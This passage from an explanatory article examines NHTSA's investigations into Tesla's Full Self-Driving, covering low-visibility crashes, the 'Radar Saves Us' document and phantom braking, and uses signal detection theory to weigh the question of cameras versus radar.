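None of the 24 requests is specifically about how accurately FSD estimates distance. The closest is for the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects, and for the accuracy of its relative-velocity measurements, in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. The answer would not show how accurately the system estimates distance, because a system could detect a vehicle at 150 metres and still misjudge its distance by 30%. Answers to other requests, for test results and crash data, might reveal distance errors.

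NHTSA also asks about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver might overlook the new alert but would have noticed the old one. The update can't have contributed to the fatal crash of November 2023, which happened before it. For each of the other crashes, investigators need the software version. They should also record the alert's type and timing, since a silent alert ten seconds before impact may be no more useful than a loud one in the last second.

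Drivers' expectations may matter too. NHTSA lists 15 public statements for Tesla to assess, including a company post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believed these might intervene later, which could help explain why the driver did not prevent a crash, but not why the software failed to respond.

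NHTSA's most widely reported request is for the messages, tests and technical reports related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had already given the agency. NHTSA says the document appears particularly relevant to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) connects the request to Tesla's decision to remove radar.

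The title suggests that someone at Tesla thought radar was useful, but doesn't indicate when or for what. If the document described tests in which radar detected vehicles that the cameras missed in fog, it would be strong evidence about radar's value and about what Tesla knew. It still wouldn't show why FSD failed in any of the nine crashes.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on "Radar Saves Us", the crash files and changes to reduce false braking. No answer from Tesla appears to be public, and Digital Trends described the investigation as still running in October.

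### Braking with nothing ahead

NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into unexpected braking on 16 February 2022. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) cites 354 complaints and estimates that the inquiry covered 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. The inquiry had grown to 695,000 cars and about 25,900 reports, most of them from Tesla's own records, by the time NHTSA closed it on 29 June 2026.

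NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the closing document, gives no cause. It describes the typical complaint as a loss of 10–20 mph at motorway speed over one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead in the lane. The deceleration could therefore be anywhere from 1.5 m/s², which is mild braking, to 8.9 m/s², which is around the limit of the tyres. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA identified no collisions.

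The braking happened only with cruise control, Autopilot or FSD engaged, and NHTSA distinguishes it from automatic emergency braking, which works in all driving modes and sounds a warning. Emergency braking is therefore unlikely to explain the typical complaint. But the three systems could have had different faults.

Many drivers reported sunny conditions with shadows on the road. A network might have mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, which would be a detection error. It might instead have registered weak evidence of an obstacle and braked because its threshold was low. It might also have detected a real vehicle in another lane and misjudged its position or path. A distance error alone is a poor explanation for braking on an empty road, because there is no vehicle to misjudge.

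NHTSA says some of Tesla's complaint and field data "aligned with" Tesla's mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. That timing is consistent with the loss of radar causing false braking, but Tesla presumably also changed the software that had combined the two sensors. Timing can also suggest the wrong cause, as with the false braking that led to a recall in late 2021, which Tesla traced to communication between two chips. A fair comparison would run the old and new software on the same recordings, with and without the radar data.

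### Why falling complaints don't identify the repair

In February and March 2022, Tesla released two firmware updates aimed at reducing unexpected braking. NHTSA later recorded 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in roughly the first half of 2026. The updates may have worked, but several kinds of change could have produced this decline.

Suppose that before an update, a car brakes for 1 shadow in 1,000 and misses 1 stopped vehicle in 1,000. After the update, it brakes for only 1 shadow in 10,000. Signal detection theory allows this improvement to come from either better sensitivity (a higher d′) or a higher threshold:

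| | Brakes for shadows | Misses stopped vehicles | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 6.2 |
| After, with better sensitivity | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 6.8 |
| After, with a higher threshold | 1 in 10,000 | 7 in 1,000 | 6.2 |

Both updates cut false braking by 90%, so drivers would have the same reason to stop complaining after either one. But the second makes the car miss seven times as many stopped vehicles. Engineers could also have left detection unchanged and made the car brake more gently when the evidence was weak, which fewer drivers would notice.

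Complaints also depend on how much people drive and how often they report a problem. The number of complaints is

C = M × q × r,

where M is the distance driven with the system engaged, q is the number of false brakings per mile and r is the share that drivers report. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of incidents fell by 58%. If the distance had grown by half while drivers became only a quarter as likely to report an event, q would have risen by 13%. These changes are invented, but the complaint counts alone can't rule them out.

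There is good evidence that r varies. NHTSA says complaints coincided with the 2021 recall, the opening of the inquiry and media coverage. In a letter of 4 May 2022, NHTSA (2022) reported 758 complaints, more than double the number given eleven weeks earlier. The additional complaints arrived at about 37 a week, much the same as earlier that year, even though Tesla had released both updates by the end of March. The updates might have done little at first, or publicity might have prompted owners to report older events and hidden a real improvement.

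In the July 2026 request for EA26002, NHTSA asks Tesla for monthly mileage since July 2024, by driving mode and vehicle model. This would help to estimate how often drivers of these models complained per mile in later years, but it wouldn't separate q from r. The requested totals also aren't divided by model year, so they would include newer cars that were not part of the braking inquiry. Even an exact value of q would not distinguish better sensitivity from a higher threshold, because telling them apart also requires the number of missed obstacles.

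Complaints provide little information about missed obstacles. NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists 1,182 owner reports for the braking inquiry, while NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists none for EA26002. NHTSA learned of the nine low-visibility crashes from mandatory crash reports, the media and Tesla. An engineer who set the threshold to minimise complaints would therefore have a reason to set it too high.

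Efforts to prevent false braking may therefore have contributed to the low-visibility crashes. No public evidence shows that they did, and the two inquiries cover different sets of cars and software. But NHTSA is asking Tesla about it, and wants a list of changes since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, with counts of correct detections, false alarms and misses, and any trade-offs Tesla observed.

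The best test would replay the same recordings, containing both shadows and stopped vehicles, through the software from before and after each change. If false braking fell and misses didn't rise, sensitivity probably improved. If misses rose as well, the engineers should adjust the new version's threshold until its false-braking rate matches the old one's, then compare the misses again.

NHTSA closed the inquiry because it saw little demonstrated hazard, and said that closing it was not a finding that no defect exists. None of the thousands of reports involved a collision, which is good evidence that this kind of braking rarely causes one, but not that the software had stopped mistaking shadows for obstacles or become better at detecting real ones.

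### Cameras alone or cameras with radar

Tesla's critics argue that different sensors fail in different conditions. Car radar uses waves about 4 mm long, which pass through fog much better than visible light does. Radar also isn't blinded by sunlight, and it measures relative velocity directly. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works better in the dark than a camera does, but fog and dust can scatter its pulses much as they scatter the light a camera relies on.

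Some of the criticism apparently came from inside Tesla. 凤凰网's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's coverage, cites earlier reports that engineers warned Musk that rain and sun could blind the cameras, and that he overruled them. It adds that Musk later conceded in a private message that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but said no satisfactory radar was available. This account is third-hand, but it fits a known weakness of older radars. A radar that can't separate objects less than 5° apart can't distinguish objects within nearly 9 metres of each other across the road at a distance of 100 metres, so it may confuse a stopped car in one lane with a harmless object beside the road.

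Musk has also argued that radar and lidar make a car less safe, because the software must decide which sensor to believe when they disagree. Such disagreement is a real problem, but its effect depends on how the software combines the sensors. Suppose that in glare the cameras miss 10% of stopped vehicles and the radar misses 20%, independently of each other. A car that brakes when either sensor detects a vehicle misses only 2%, but it also brakes for the false alarms of both. A car that brakes only when both detect one has fewer false alarms but misses 28%, more than it would miss with cameras alone. Most designers would instead weigh the evidence from each sensor and trust the cameras less in glare.

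Tesla also points to its overall safety record. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports that cars using FSD travelled 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions, which Tesla defines as those that deploy an airbag. Tesla estimates the American average at about 699,000 miles. Teslas that people drove manually with active safety features are a closer comparison. They had a major collision about every 2.1 million miles, so cars using FSD travelled 2.4 to 2.7 times as far between major collisions.

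These figures can't show whether radar would help, because they compare FSD with manual driving, not with the same software plus radar. They could also hide a serious weakness in poor visibility. If 1% of miles were in glare, fog or dust, and the collision rate there were ten times the rate elsewhere, the overall rate would rise by only 9%. Drivers may also switch FSD off when visibility is poor, which would make its record look better.

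Tesla's removal of radar in 2021 offers a better comparison. Researchers could compare collisions per mile in poor visibility for otherwise similar cars built just before and just after the change. They would need to choose a period when the older cars still used their radar, and to allow for differences in software and drivers. NHTSA has requested Tesla's low-visibility tests from before and after the change, and has asked what each sensor did in every version from 2020 to 2026. The agency describes FSD as relying exclusively on cameras, but Miller reports that Tesla quietly restored radar in late 2023. Tesla's answer could show which account is correct.

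The cause of the nine crashes doesn't determine which sensors are safer overall. Radar might have prevented all nine, but cameras alone could still be safer if radar caused more crashes of equal severity elsewhere. Adding radar could also make the fleet safer even if the cameras had recorded every vehicle clearly and the network had failed to detect them, though better training might then have prevented the same crashes.

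Because the car recorded no radar data, investigators can't replay the crash with radar. They could instead drive a test car with cameras and radar along the same road in similar light or dust, with a soft target where the other vehicle stood. If the radar detected the target in time and the cameras didn't, radar might have prevented the crash. Investigators would still need the original camera data and the software version the car was running to find out whether the vehicle was missing from the images or the network overlooked it.
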